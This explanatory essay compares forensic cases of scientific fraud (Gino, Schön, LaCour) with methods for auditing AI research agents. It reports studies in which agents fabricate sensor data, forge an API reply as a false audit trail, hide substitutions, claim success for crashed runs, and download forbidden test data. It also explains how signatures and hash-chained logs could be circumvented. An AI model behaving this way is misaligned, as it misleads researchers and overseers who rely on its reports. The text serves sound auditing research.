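When two versions of a dataset differ, someone still has to show which is the original. For another of Gino's papers, from 2020, Harvard compared the posted data with the records on the survey platform Qualtrics and found 168 altered rows. Gino suggested that someone with her login might have changed the Qualtrics data instead. In *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024) tested this by comparing the ratings in each version with the participants' written comments. One participant described a networking event as "dirty", and the rating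 was the maximum on Qualtrics but "not dirty at all" in the posted data. Across the 104 rows with changed ratings of this sort, the comments agreed with the Qualtrics ratings and conflicted with the posted ones.

Finding the original doesn't identify who changed the copy. Harvard's committee considered two explanations from Gino, that research assistants had made honest errors and that somebody else had tampered with the data. It found neither persuasive and held her responsible. In March 2023 it recommended firing her, as Isaac reported in *Harvard Business School Investigation Report Recommended Firing Francesca Gino*.

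*Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarises a timeline by Harvard's forensic expert, Julian Ackert, that bears on the same question. The assistant emailed the 2012 paper's data to Gino on Friday 16 July 2010, and she saved the file on Saturday evening. Less than 22 hours later, she emailed her co-authors results based on a version with three extra rows and many changed values. Simonsohn concludes that nobody but Gino had time to make the changes. Gino has sued both Simonsohn and Harvard.

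### A file with two dates

In October 2023 Gino announced that she had found a file that matched the published results, and said Harvard should have used it. Harvard alleges that she fabricated the file. According to Ackert, the laptop's operating system listed the file as last modified on 17 July 2010, but the date stored inside the Excel file was 23 September 2023. Saving a file updates both dates, while copying it updates only the operating system's date, so that date should never be the earlier of the two. Ackert concluded that someone had backdated the file.

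An owner can change a date on a laptop fairly easily. The computer's system log, which few users ever open, recorded a USB drive being plugged in on 23 September 2023 and the file arriving 18 seconds later. Harvard had also held a copy of the laptop's contents since 2021, out of Gino's reach, and the file with the same name in that copy had different contents. Simonsohn notes that Gino denies creating a backdated file and says she found a genuine one among materials from her former office.

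The courts have not settled whether Gino altered data. In August 2026 her lawyers argued that Harvard had never proved misconduct, the business-school news site Poets&Quants reported. In early November a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had altered data (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

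Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract. She also says that both sides' forensic experts disagreed with the timeline of computer files behind Harvard's finding on the 2020 paper. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that Harvard's counterclaim over the allegedly fabricated file and its request for sanctions over destroyed evidence are still pending.

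### Who could have written an AI's record

An AI agent's trail also contains records that differ in who could have changed them.

| Record | Who could alter it | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | The model, or anyone who controls its software | What the model claimed |
| Log of commands and outputs | The operator, and the agent if it can write to the log's folder | Event authenticity |
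| File dates and version history | Anyone in control of the computer, unless an outsider holds a copy | Provenance: when a file existed and what changed |
| Cryptographic signature | Whoever holds the signing key | Provenance: which system issued the text |
| Recomputed output | Whoever supplies the model and settings for the check | Provenance: whether the named model produced the text |

These records can show that a model wrote a step or that a command ran, but not that the step led to the answer, so they cannot establish faithfulness.

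The log is the most useful of them for catching an invented run, provided nobody has edited it. Software can make edits visible with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. For each new entry $e_i$, the software computes a hash $h_i$ from the entry and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

If the engineer in the edited-log example had deleted a line from such a log, every later hash would have stopped matching, but the engineer could have recomputed them all. To rule that out, someone else has to hold the final hash, such as a journal that receives it on the day the run ends. Git, which most developers use to track changes to code, links its versions in much the same way and has the same weakness. A chain of hashes also can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

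### Signed reasoning that nobody outside can read

A signature is harder to forge than a log because only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one. Its value as proof depends on what the key's owner chose to sign. Anthropic attaches a signature to each block of reasoning from its Claude models, but outsiders can't read the reasoning because no setting returns the raw text, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty block, which is the default on the newest models. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. The signature field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer's software sends back unchanged so that Claude can continue from it.

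OpenAI and Google introduced similar arrangements in 2025, with summaries for people to read and encrypted or signed data for software to send back. But anyone who runs a downloadable model such as Qwen 3-4B can read its whole trace.

According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the signature on Amazon's cloud service verifies that Claude generated a block when software sends it back. Outsiders can't check the signature themselves because Anthropic holds the key. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that he opened the logs Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer and found a 600-character signature but no text where he expected reasoning.

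The signature doesn't prove that the text beside it is genuine, either. When a block is empty, Anthropic's servers ignore any text added to it and rebuild the reasoning from the encrypted copy. A forger could therefore paste an invented paragraph next to a genuine signature, and the servers would still accept the block. Genuine blocks can also fail the check. In January 2026 a fault caused invalid-signature errors, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised developers not to mix traffic between its own service and those of Amazon and Google.

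Even a valid signature on a complete, readable trace would not expose the fitted explanation. It would correctly show that the model wrote the paragraph about false alarms, even if the cutoff was chosen for another reason. A trace containing the invented run could be signed too. A summary adds another possible mismatch, because it may not match the trace, which itself may not match what produced the answer.

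### Recomputing the text

Inference verification tests whether a named model produced a text without relying on a signature. The checker needs the model, the prompt, the settings and the recorded output. For each token $t_i$ in the output, the checker gives the model the prompt $q$ and all the recorded tokens before $t_i$, and the model computes a probability

$$p(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

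If the checker also has the random numbers that the software used to pick tokens, the checker should get the same tokens. Small differences in rounding between computers will change a few, so the check has to allow some mismatches. Without those random numbers, the checker can only test whether the tokens are about as probable as the model's own output usually is. This test should expose a company that sells an expensive model and secretly runs a much cheaper one, but a model closely related to the named one might pass.

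An edited trace is harder to catch. If someone inserted a sentence that the model might well have written, only the inserted tokens could look odd, because the model would have continued normally from there. The check also cannot test the outputs of commands, since the model received them as input. For a closed model, only the developer or an inspector the developer approves can run the check.

### Fifty claims, half of them false

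Auditors also need to find the relevant part of a record, which can run to millions of lines. In *DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026), Queen, Ciucă and colleagues measured how much this depends on how a system keeps its records. DiscoveryAgent is a research agent that saves each query with its report and a snapshot of the code, and keeps a running summary of its findings. The researchers compared it with Kosmos, another AI research system, and with an ordinary coding agent working in a loop.

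All three had built programs to classify variable stars. The team took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections. An AI auditor then had to find the altered claims with the help of the system's records. Its score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of flagged claims that really were false, with recall $R$, the share of false claims that it flagged:

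$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

With DiscoveryAgent's records, the strongest auditor scored 0.965, roughly what it would get by catching 24 of the 25 false claims with one false alarm. Scores were lower with the other two systems' records, and fell further when the auditors were weaker models. Given only the reports, the strongest auditor scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the false ones.

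Most of the errors that auditors missed in the other systems' records were hard to catch because of where the evidence was stored. One Kosmos claim inflated the share of stars with data in a particular colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the true value. The coding agent's altered report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was spread across separate experiments.

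Queen and colleagues also gave human reviewers an hour to find planted errors in a paper based on DiscoveryAgent's work. Four reviewers with the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while four who also had the saved records and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the records from that of the auditor. In a separate audit, an AI auditor found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it had been told to avoid, and traced the download to one round of work. The team restored the version saved before that round and reran the rest with tighter controls.

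These results apply to cases where the report is false but the log is accurate. The researchers altered the claims after the work was done and left the records alone, so the study's design ensured that the records met the condition about who could have written them. An agent that falsified its log to match its report would be much harder to catch.

### Attaching evidence to each claim

Even an honest, complete log may not show what supports a given sentence. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe a paper by The AI Scientist, an agent that runs experiments and writes them up. The paper aimed to make training use fewer resources without losing accuracy. The agent measured higher accuracy and higher resource use, then presented this as improved training efficiency. Every run in its log could be genuine without supporting that claim. Repeating the steps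 may not reveal the basis for a claim either, because the model may choose differently the second time.

They propose that agents link each important claim to the specific evidence for and against it as they write. An auditor could then go straight from the claim "improved efficiency" to the cost measurement behind it. Their draft standard, Auditable Autonomous Research, would measure how many claims have these links, whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the report discloses contradictions, and how much work an audit takes.

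If the agent creates the links itself, they are only further claims. They save the auditor time, but they count as evidence only where they lead to something the agent couldn't have written, such as a protected log.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that research tools should by default log everything agents do. Scientists can question a human colleague, whose reputation suffers if the answers prove false. An agent has no reputation to lose, and its answers may not reflect what it did, so Mo wants automatic records to replace that pressure. No major journal yet requires authors to submit such logs.

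Mo also lists the drawbacks. Logs take up storage and may contain sensitive data, and researchers already short of time would have more paperwork. Poorer laboratories might struggle to keep up, and scientists might avoid speculative work if others could inspect it too early. Mo suggests subsidies, a gradual introduction and exemptions for exploratory research.

Trade secrets are probably the harder obstacle for companies. A full log can expose unpublished methods, and recomputing an output requires the model, which developers of closed models don't release. As a partial solution, a company could deposit a log's final hash with a journal when the work ends and show the log to an inspector only if someone disputes the result. The company would have to keep the log intact until then.

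## Repeating the work

An outsider who can't see a company's logs may still be able to do the work again and compare the results. People use the word replication for several different ways of doing this, and each tests a different part of a trail. Someone who doubts the agent's 84.7% accuracy for the spam filter could do any of the following:

- *Run a new experiment*: label a fresh set of messages and measure the filter on those.
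- *Re-analyse the original data*: take the filter's saved verdicts on the 1,000 test messages and count the correct ones.
- *Re-execute the code*: run the agent's own script again on the same messages.
- *Re-check the derivation*: go over the steps from 847 correct verdicts to 84.7%.

| Act | What a match supports | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New experiment | The claim about the world | Whether the original experiment took place |
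| Re-analysis | The reported number follows from the data | Whether anyone collected the data |
| Re-execution | The code produces the number | Whether the code does what the report describes |
| Re-checking | The conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the premises are true, and how the author reached the conclusion |

None of the four can show that the written steps led the author to the conclusion. A mismatch is often harder to interpret than a match, as physicists found when they tried to repeat Jan Hendrik Schön's work.

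### Schön's results at Bell Labs

Around 2000, Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, seemed to be producing one breakthrough after another, including a transistor made from a single organic molecule and the first plastic superconductor. Some scientists thought he was certain to win a Nobel prize, according to Times Higher Education. Other laboratories tried to reproduce his results and couldn't.

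That alone didn't prove much. The devices were hard to make, and Schön might simply have been better at it. As Semiconductor Digest pointed out at the time, publishing results that others have difficulty duplicating is not misconduct. Honest results often fail to replicate. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to reproduce machine learning papers, mentions an earlier attempt to reproduce 255 papers without the authors' code, which succeeded for only 162. The people repeating the work can also be at fault. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, showed that ordinary flexibility in designing and analysing a replication makes it easy to publish a false failure.

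Bell Labs managers heard about problems with Schön's work in autumn 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds That One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*. They changed their minds after physicists noticed, in spring 2002, that published curves from supposedly different experiments had identical noise.

A measured curve is a signal plus noise, the small random wobble from the instrument and its surroundings. Two similar devices may well give the same signal, but the noise should differ with every measurement, even on the same device. If the noise at each point could take any of ten values with equal probability, the noise in two genuine curves would match at 20 given points about once in $10^{20}$ tries. Salon (2002) reported that Schön called the duplicated figures a clerical error and offered substitutes.

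Bell Labs appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) explain in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that they could neither repeat the work nor go back to the raw data. Schön had kept no systematic laboratory records, and he had deleted almost all his raw data files, reportedly because his computer was short of memory. No working devices remained, and the equipment used for many of the key experiments no longer gave such good results. No colleague had witnessed the most important measurements. The committee concluded that nobody could directly confirm or refute the claims.

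The committee did have electronic drafts of many of the papers that contained the processed data behind the graphs. The data showed that Schön had reused whole data sets, single curves and parts of curves for different materials, and had drawn some curves from mathematical functions. In one figure about superconductivity in a plastic called polythiophene, the same curves appeared several times. Schön agreed that these data were invalid but couldn't explain where they came from, and the committee concluded that they could not be real measurements.

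The investigating committee found misconduct by Schön in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined and cleared all his co-authors. It found six more allegations troubling, but the evidence for them was not compelling. Schön said he had substituted curves to give a more convincing picture of behaviour he had really observed. Without raw files or devices, he could not support this claim.

### LaCour's survey

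In December 2014 Michael LaCour, a graduate student at UCLA, and the political scientist Donald Green reported in *Science* that a 20-minute doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser made voters feel warmer towards gay people for over a year. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, describe how the study was discredited when two of them tried to build on it.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and wanted to extend it. They were surprised that voters' answers barely changed between survey rounds and that such a large share of people had taken part. They put their doubts aside and launched a pilot on 6 May 2015.

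Their response rate was notably lower than the original study's, in which more than 12% of invited voters had agreed to take part and nearly 90% of those had come back for later rounds. They hoped to copy the original procedure, so they contacted the survey firm they believed had done the work. The firm had never heard of the project or the employee they asked for, and said it couldn't have done much of the recruitment the paper described.

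They went back to the data. Voters had rated their feelings towards gay men and lesbians from 0 to 100, and the first-round ratings looked just like those in a national survey from 2012 that LaCour had access to. To compare two sets of ratings, the team used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \left| F_1(x) - F_2(x) \right|,$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of people in each set who gave a rating of $x$ or lower. Here $D$ was 0.0087, so the two shares never differed by more than 0.87 percentage points. Five comparisons with other surveys, two of them analysed in two ways, gave values between 0.17 and 0.28. Even the Californians in the national survey differed more from LaCour's supposed Los Angeles voters ($D$ = 0.06) than the country as a whole did.

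The later rounds looked like the first round with random noise added. People tend to choose exactly 50 on such scales, and in the control group of the second experiment 231 of 1,203 did so in the first round. In the next round only 34 of 1,039 did, while the number who chose exactly 0 rose from 1 to 38. Broockman and colleagues could imitate a later round by taking the national survey, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8.4, and then changing values above 100 to 100 and values below 0 to 0, which explains the extra zeros.

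They also re-analysed the posted data to make sure it was the file behind the paper, and they got exactly the published effect of 6.8 points. If they had stopped there, the result would have appeared to replicate, even though the survey was invented.

Green asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May, 13 days after the pilot began. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that LaCour admitted the $793,000 in research grants he had claimed did not exist. The pilot's low response rate mattered because it gave Broockman and Kalla a practical reason to ask how the original team had done the work. It wasn't what exposed the survey, since it could have had many innocent causes.

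In 2016 Broockman and Kalla published a real canvassing experiment in Miami, which found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. An item from NASW (2016), the US association of science writers, called this an apparent vindication of the face-to-face approach. The experiment covered a different topic, so it does not confirm LaCour's numbers. It does show that a general claim can hold up even when the researcher who made it invented the data, and that a successful new experiment can't clear an earlier researcher of fraud.

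### What a proof checker certifies

Everything a reader needs to check a mathematical derivation should be on the page, so the check doesn't depend on finding devices or respondents. But checking a long proof by hand is slow, and people miss mistakes. Formal proof checkers do this mechanically. In Lean, currently the most prominent, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small core program verifies that every step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms or from results it has already checked.

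If a proof checker such as Lean accepts the code, the theorem in it follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. The check doesn't establish that this theorem is the intended one. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is divisible by 7, which is true only because there are no such primes. Someone therefore has to compare the definitions, the statement and any extra assumptions with the intended problem, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The check also covers only the code, so an accompanying English explanation could still contain an error.

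OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations shows what a certificate can and can't settle. The equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI proved that a flow that starts out smooth can break down by reaching infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This is one of the answers the official prize problem allows. Roughly 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the formal version in Lean. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that such formal proofs were extremely tedious to write until very recently. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run the check, so readers don't have to take the company's word for the mathematics.

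Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes a continuing dispute about where the method came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had used a smooth outside force to solve a related problem about the simpler Euler equations, building on work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In a public statement, Buckmaster writes that OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing about the pair's progress, and that almost nobody else he knew of was working on this approach. The pair had been putting all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. He writes that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and that he is not accusing anyone.

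OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms that rumours of other solutions prompted the effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. The company says it gave the agents every version of the official problem, with and without an outside force, and that the resulting proofs differ significantly from the pair's. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Some of the resemblance may come from published work, since Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

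Checking a proof in Lean can't show where its method came from. The same file would pass whether the agents worked out the method unaided, read about it in published papers, or used a model that had learned from someone's drafts. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the prompts, the agents' messages and a record of the training data. Only OpenAI has most of these, though it did offer to show the pair its prompts.

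A proof can also pass a check without anyone understanding it. Buckmaster describes the first machine-written proof of the pair's Euler result as the most horrendous he had ever read. Lean verified it on 22 August, and the pair then worked around the clock to understand it.

### Asking the model again

An auditor can repeat a language model's reasoning much more easily than a scientist's experiment. The simplest way is to send the same prompt many times. The traces will differ because the software picks tokens partly at random, but an answer that keeps changing probably isn't reliable.

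Some of this variation is normal, so the auditor needs to know how much to expect. *RSIHub* (2026), a study of software for improving agents, measures the variation by running an unchanged agent twice under identical settings and counting the tasks on which the two runs disagree. *From Reproduction to Replication*, by Kim, Wilf and colleagues, reports that agents re-implementing experiments from research papers succeed significantly more often in five tries than in one. A single failed repeat is therefore weak evidence against a trail.

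Agreement between repeated samples is weak evidence that a model did the work it reports. The small model that put nearly all its probability on 17 would give 17 in almost every sample without measuring anything. If a model writes an invented count of 847 with probability 0.9, ten separate samples will all contain it about 35% of the time.

The auditor can remove the randomness by fixing the model's weights $\theta$, the prompt $q$, and the settings and random numbers $s$. The trace $r$ and the answer $a$ are then the output of a fixed calculation:

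$$(r, a) = f(\theta, q, s)$$

Inference verification reruns a named model to test whether it produced a text, but an exact repeat doesn't show whether the reasoning trace is faithful.

In the fitted explanation, a colleague's note led the agent to its cutoff of 0.6. An exact repeat preserves whatever caused the answer, including the note, so the agent will choose 0.6 for the same hidden reason and write the same misleading paragraph about false alarms, word for word. To learn whether the note mattered, the auditor would have to change something, for instance by deleting the note.

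An agent's run is harder to repeat exactly, because the files and web pages it used have to be the same as they were the first time. Researchers often don't report how well they managed this. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) discusses two methods, DoVer and CausalFlow, that change part of an agent's run and then continue it. Neither comes with a measurement of how closely a replay matches the original. A third, AgentDebug, restarts a run from the step where it went wrong, but its paper does not explain how the system gets back to that point.

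### Running the agent's code again

Running the code again is a better test of event authenticity, because it recomputes the results from the data. But the auditor also needs the execution traces and the seeds, which are the starting values for a program's random numbers. Without the seed, a small mismatch with the reported result may be due to chance. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of the systems came with published code but only 38% with execution traces and seeds.

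An agent can also write the result directly into its script. A program that just prints 84.7% will print it on every computer, whether or not the experiment was run. *EXP-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents can carry out research experiments, therefore checks for fake or hard-coded data before running an agent's code in a clean environment.

Mismatches are common even for good papers. *PaperDoctor* (2026), a system that gives feedback on research papers, tried to rerun experiments from highly rated papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Of 167 planned runs, 132 worked, but only 19 gave the reported number. For a set of AI-written papers, 18 of 86 planned runs worked, and 13 of those matched. The kind of experiment probably matters a great deal, since experiments that involve training a model passed only 11.3% of the time once they ran. The higher match rate therefore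 doesn't show that the AI-written papers were more honest.

The auditor may also be unreliable, particularly if it is another AI agent. In *RECLAIM*, the strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers whose code, data and trained models were all available, and 12% of papers without code.

### Code that ran a different experiment

Even when the code runs and the numbers match, the experiment may differ from the one reported. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had their own agent, ABE-Ralph, try to reproduce 30 well-known machine learning methods. The code ran successfully in 93% of cases, but their checks flagged 17 of the 30 runs. Of those 17, 16 had left out part of the planned work. In six runs the agent had departed from the required procedure, and in five a core part of the method or comparison was missing or had failed.

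One of the methods, DDIM, generates images, and its main advantage is that it is faster than an older method, DDPM. The agent never ran DDPM, so it had nothing to compare the speed with. Another, PEGASUS, summarises text and relies on a specially pretrained model. When that model failed to download, the agent trained one from scratch on 50,000 examples. The replacement scored 32% below one rival and 55% below another, which reversed the original finding without really testing it.

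The count of 17 flagged runs doesn't measure fabrication, because some problems came from limited computing power, and in two runs the agent had only given a file or a measurement an unexpected name, such as "acc" for "accuracy". Software sorted the failures partly by searching for phrases like "never started", and a language model reviewed the results. Yu and colleagues also give two different accounts of one failure in a system that looks up documents before answering. In one account, the agent replaced the answer generator with a simple text lookup, and in the other, the generator fell back on its own memory.

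Comparing numbers contributed little to their system. Its average score, 44.2 out of 100, fell by 0.7 points when they switched off the numerical check and by 5.5 when they switched off the review of whether the experiment made sense. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), which grades AI systems on scientific analysis, found a similar gap between consistency and correctness. The claims of GPT-5.6 on a low setting agreed with its own results 97.9% of the time, but its results scored only 47.2% against the scientific target.

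The clearest case in *Beyond Execution* involves PPO, a method for training a program by trial and error. The agent was meant to test it on simulated robots, which need continuous control, meaning smoothly varying forces. All nine robot runs crashed. The agent still reported success at continuous control, misattributing a result from a much simpler task in which a cart balances a pole by moving left or right. Anyone who reran the code would probably see the same nine crashes and the same balanced pole. They would find the false claim only by comparing the report with what had run.

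## Checking AI research agents' papers against their own files

A committee that doubts a scientist's paper will try to compare the published figures with the notebooks and data files. Schön's investigators mostly couldn't, because he had deleted the files. An AI research agent normally leaves its paper, code, logs and results in one folder, so an auditor can check far more of its work. Researchers have checked several hundred agents' papers this way.

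Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, describe an agent asked to analyse sensor readings from industrial machinery. The data file contained only nine column headings. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, fabricated the readings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file.

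An agent can also put a real number in the wrong place, which is called misattribution. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper in which an agent credited its new method with a score of 0.9992. The agent's files did contain that score, but it belonged to the baseline, the method used for comparison.

An agent makes an undisclosed substitution when it describes different work from what it did. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave a dataset to a research agent called Agent Laboratory. In one run, the agent made a synthetic dataset instead. It wrote in its log that this would be quicker, but never mentioned the change in its paper.

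An auditor can catch the invented sensor readings only by opening the input file, and the borrowed score only by finding out which run produced it. The auditor also has to read the code, because the paper may match the results file perfectly despite an undisclosed substitution.

### An empty file and an order to finish

SciIntegrity-Bench contains 33 research tasks, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct. Yang and colleagues meant every task to force an agent to either admit failure or cheat. A few tasks don't quite do this. One asks for a classifier's accuracy on data with noisy labels, which an agent can measure and report honestly.

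Seven models each attempted 33 tasks once, for a total of 231 runs. Each model worked in a simple loop with tools for running code and writing files, and could end the run by declaring the task done or impossible. The researchers then reviewed the reports and logs using a checklist for each task, and found explicit misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%). Including runs with unsound work but no misconduct raises the total to 34.2%. Claude had one outright failure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had two, and Kimi 2.5 Pro, a Chinese model, had 12. No model failed the tasks that checked whether it would tune on test data or report only the flattering metrics.

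The agents' standard instructions were also not to stop because of missing data, with a warning that nobody would answer questions. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the order not to stop by removing it from the three missing-data tasks and repeating each task three times with every model.

| Outcome | With the order | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent generated synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
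| Agent did so without saying so | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

The order hardly affected how often agents made up data, but it strongly affected whether they admitted it. An agent that says its data are simulated has produced a useless maintenance schedule, but it hasn't misled anyone about where the numbers came from. Deleting a few paragraphs of instructions therefore removed most of the undisclosed fabrication in these tasks. Anyone investigating a suspicious paper by an agent should ask for the prompt as well as the log.

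Yang and colleagues write that all seven models generated synthetic data when the real data were missing, but GPT-5.2 never did so in their repeated runs. The other six made up readings for the empty sensor file every time they were told to finish. None of the six was consistent about disclosing this, even though the software was set to favour the most probable token at every step. An auditor who saw only one run could have judged the same model honest or dishonest, depending on the run.

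The rates for particular kinds of misconduct are very rough because each kind had only three tasks. The researchers also did the labelling themselves and did not measure how well they agreed. They tried using a language model to label instead, but its accuracy stayed below 85% even when it had the checklist and the full log.

### Records that the agent made up

Some agents went further and produced documents that seemed to support their invented results. Yang and colleagues call this false audit trail construction. In one task, agents had to send interview excerpts to a particular Claude model through Anthropic's API, but they had no access key. An agent running on Qwen wrote the reply itself, in the API's format, with a plausible message ID and usage statistics. It then delivered an analysis of the interviews as if Claude had answered.

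Kimi had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into instructions for making copper nanoparticles. For a step marked in the notebook as not fully written down, Kimi supplied a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute and a solvent, and attributed them to a "literature correlation" step. Someone following such instructions in a laboratory could get hurt. In the sensor case, the script that generated the 2,400 rows was named and laid out like an ordinary data-preparation step.

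An auditor who only checks that a supporting file exists will accept all of this. None of it is useful evidence of provenance, because the agent could write every one of these files. The researchers' own copy of the empty sensor file is better evidence, and so is a protected log showing no request to Anthropic.

Yang and colleagues describe these trails as a second layer of deception, which may be too strong. The interview task apparently required a file containing the API's reply, so Qwen may have made one up just to meet that requirement. Yang and colleagues also suggest a simpler cause, that language models treat a gap as something to fill. The fake reply is equally misleading to an auditor whatever the motive.

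An agent's working files can also contain evidence against its report. In another task, Kimi was fitting a curve to measurements of flame speed, which should fall steadily as pressure rises. It noticed that the speed jumped from about 19.5 to about 32.5 cm/s at 82 kPa. It then split the data at exactly that point, fitted the tidy part almost perfectly, and reported two combustion regimes. It offered four possible physical explanations but did not list a faulty measurement as a possibility. Someone reading only the report would take this for a discovery, without seeing from the working files that the agent had noticed an anomaly and never investigated it.

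### From each number to the code

SciIntegrity-Bench sets traps, so its rates say little about ordinary papers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, checked 144 existing papers instead. Of these, 90 came from three automated research systems, and 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. Their tool, FabScore, uses a coding agent (here Anthropic's Claude Code) and works in four stages:

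1. *Extraction.* The coding agent lists every numerical result in the tables and results section, along with the figures. Each entry counts as one claim.
2. *Static analysis.* It reads the code and saved outputs without running anything, looking for support or for a contradiction.
3. *Execution.* If reading doesn't settle a claim, it runs the relevant experiment.
4. *Verdict.* It marks the claim as verified, unverifiable (for lack of code or lack of evidence), or fabricated at the level of the data, the experiment or the result.

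When a claim has several faults, the verdict is based on the one from the earliest stage of the work. A claim based on a made-up dataset therefore counts as data fabrication, even if its final number is also wrong.

Of the 6,978 claims in the 144 papers, FabScore verified 50.0%, classed 21.2% as fabricated, and left 28.8% undecided. One conference paper reported that its method reached its goal 85.5% of the time, give or take 4.5 points. The code set the success rate at 0.85 and added random noise to it. A rerun can't expose this, and the noise would pass as natural variation in a statistical test, so the auditor has to read the code.

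Six AI researchers checked the fabrication verdicts in 30 of the papers, with two people looking at each one. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. The reviewers could see FabScore's verdict and explanation, which probably made them more likely to agree. Nobody measured recall, because that would have meant searching every paper for fabrications by hand.

The same test gives some indication of recall, because Chen and colleagues also tried OpenAI's Codex as the coding agent. Codex flagged 337 claims in the 30 papers, and the reviewers confirmed 270 of them, a precision of 80.1%. If the two tools divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code must have missed at least 128 fabrications that Codex found, and its recall can't be higher than about 53%. A clean report from FabScore is therefore much weaker evidence than a flagged claim.

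### Is a wrong formula a fabrication?

Chen and colleagues count any discrepancy between a paper and what its code does or produces. Most of their cases, 1,174 claims, are experiment fabrications, which a language model sorted by cause. The last column of this table gives the nearest description of the same conduct by a human scientist.

| Cause | Share of experiment fabrications | In a human's paper |
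|---|---|---|
| Simulated or hard-coded values replaced part of the experiment | 44.6% | Fabrication |
| A formula or metric gave wrong values | 24.0% | Usually an error |
| The steps or their order differed from the description | 18.8% | Error or undisclosed substitution |
| The named model or dataset was unavailable | 3.8% | Depends on what the author used instead |
| A bug made the code run incorrectly | 3.5% | Error |

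A scientist who used the wrong formula would have to correct the paper, but few people would call that making up data, and US misconduct rules exempt honest error. Counting only the claims with hard-coded or simulated values, plus the 64 or so that use mock data in place of real data, leaves roughly 590 claims, or about 8% of the total. This figure is rough because it depends on how the language model sorted the claims, but it is much closer to what "fabrication" means in a misconduct case.

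The broad count is still useful to readers who only want to know whether to rely on a number, since a wrong formula can make a result as unreliable as fabrication can. But it's a poor basis for saying that agents fabricate a fifth of their results.

The 206 result fabrications are the closest equivalent to mismatches between a paper and a notebook. In 85.9% of them, the reported value conflicted with a saved log or results file. One paper by FARS, a research system from 2026, reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where the results file recorded 2.2. Another 10.2% conflicted with the output when FabScore reran the code. Only 2.9%, about six claims, were mathematically impossible, so GRIM and similar checks that use only the paper would have caught very few. The category also includes misattribution, because FabScore's instructions count a number from the wrong run as a result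 fabrication.

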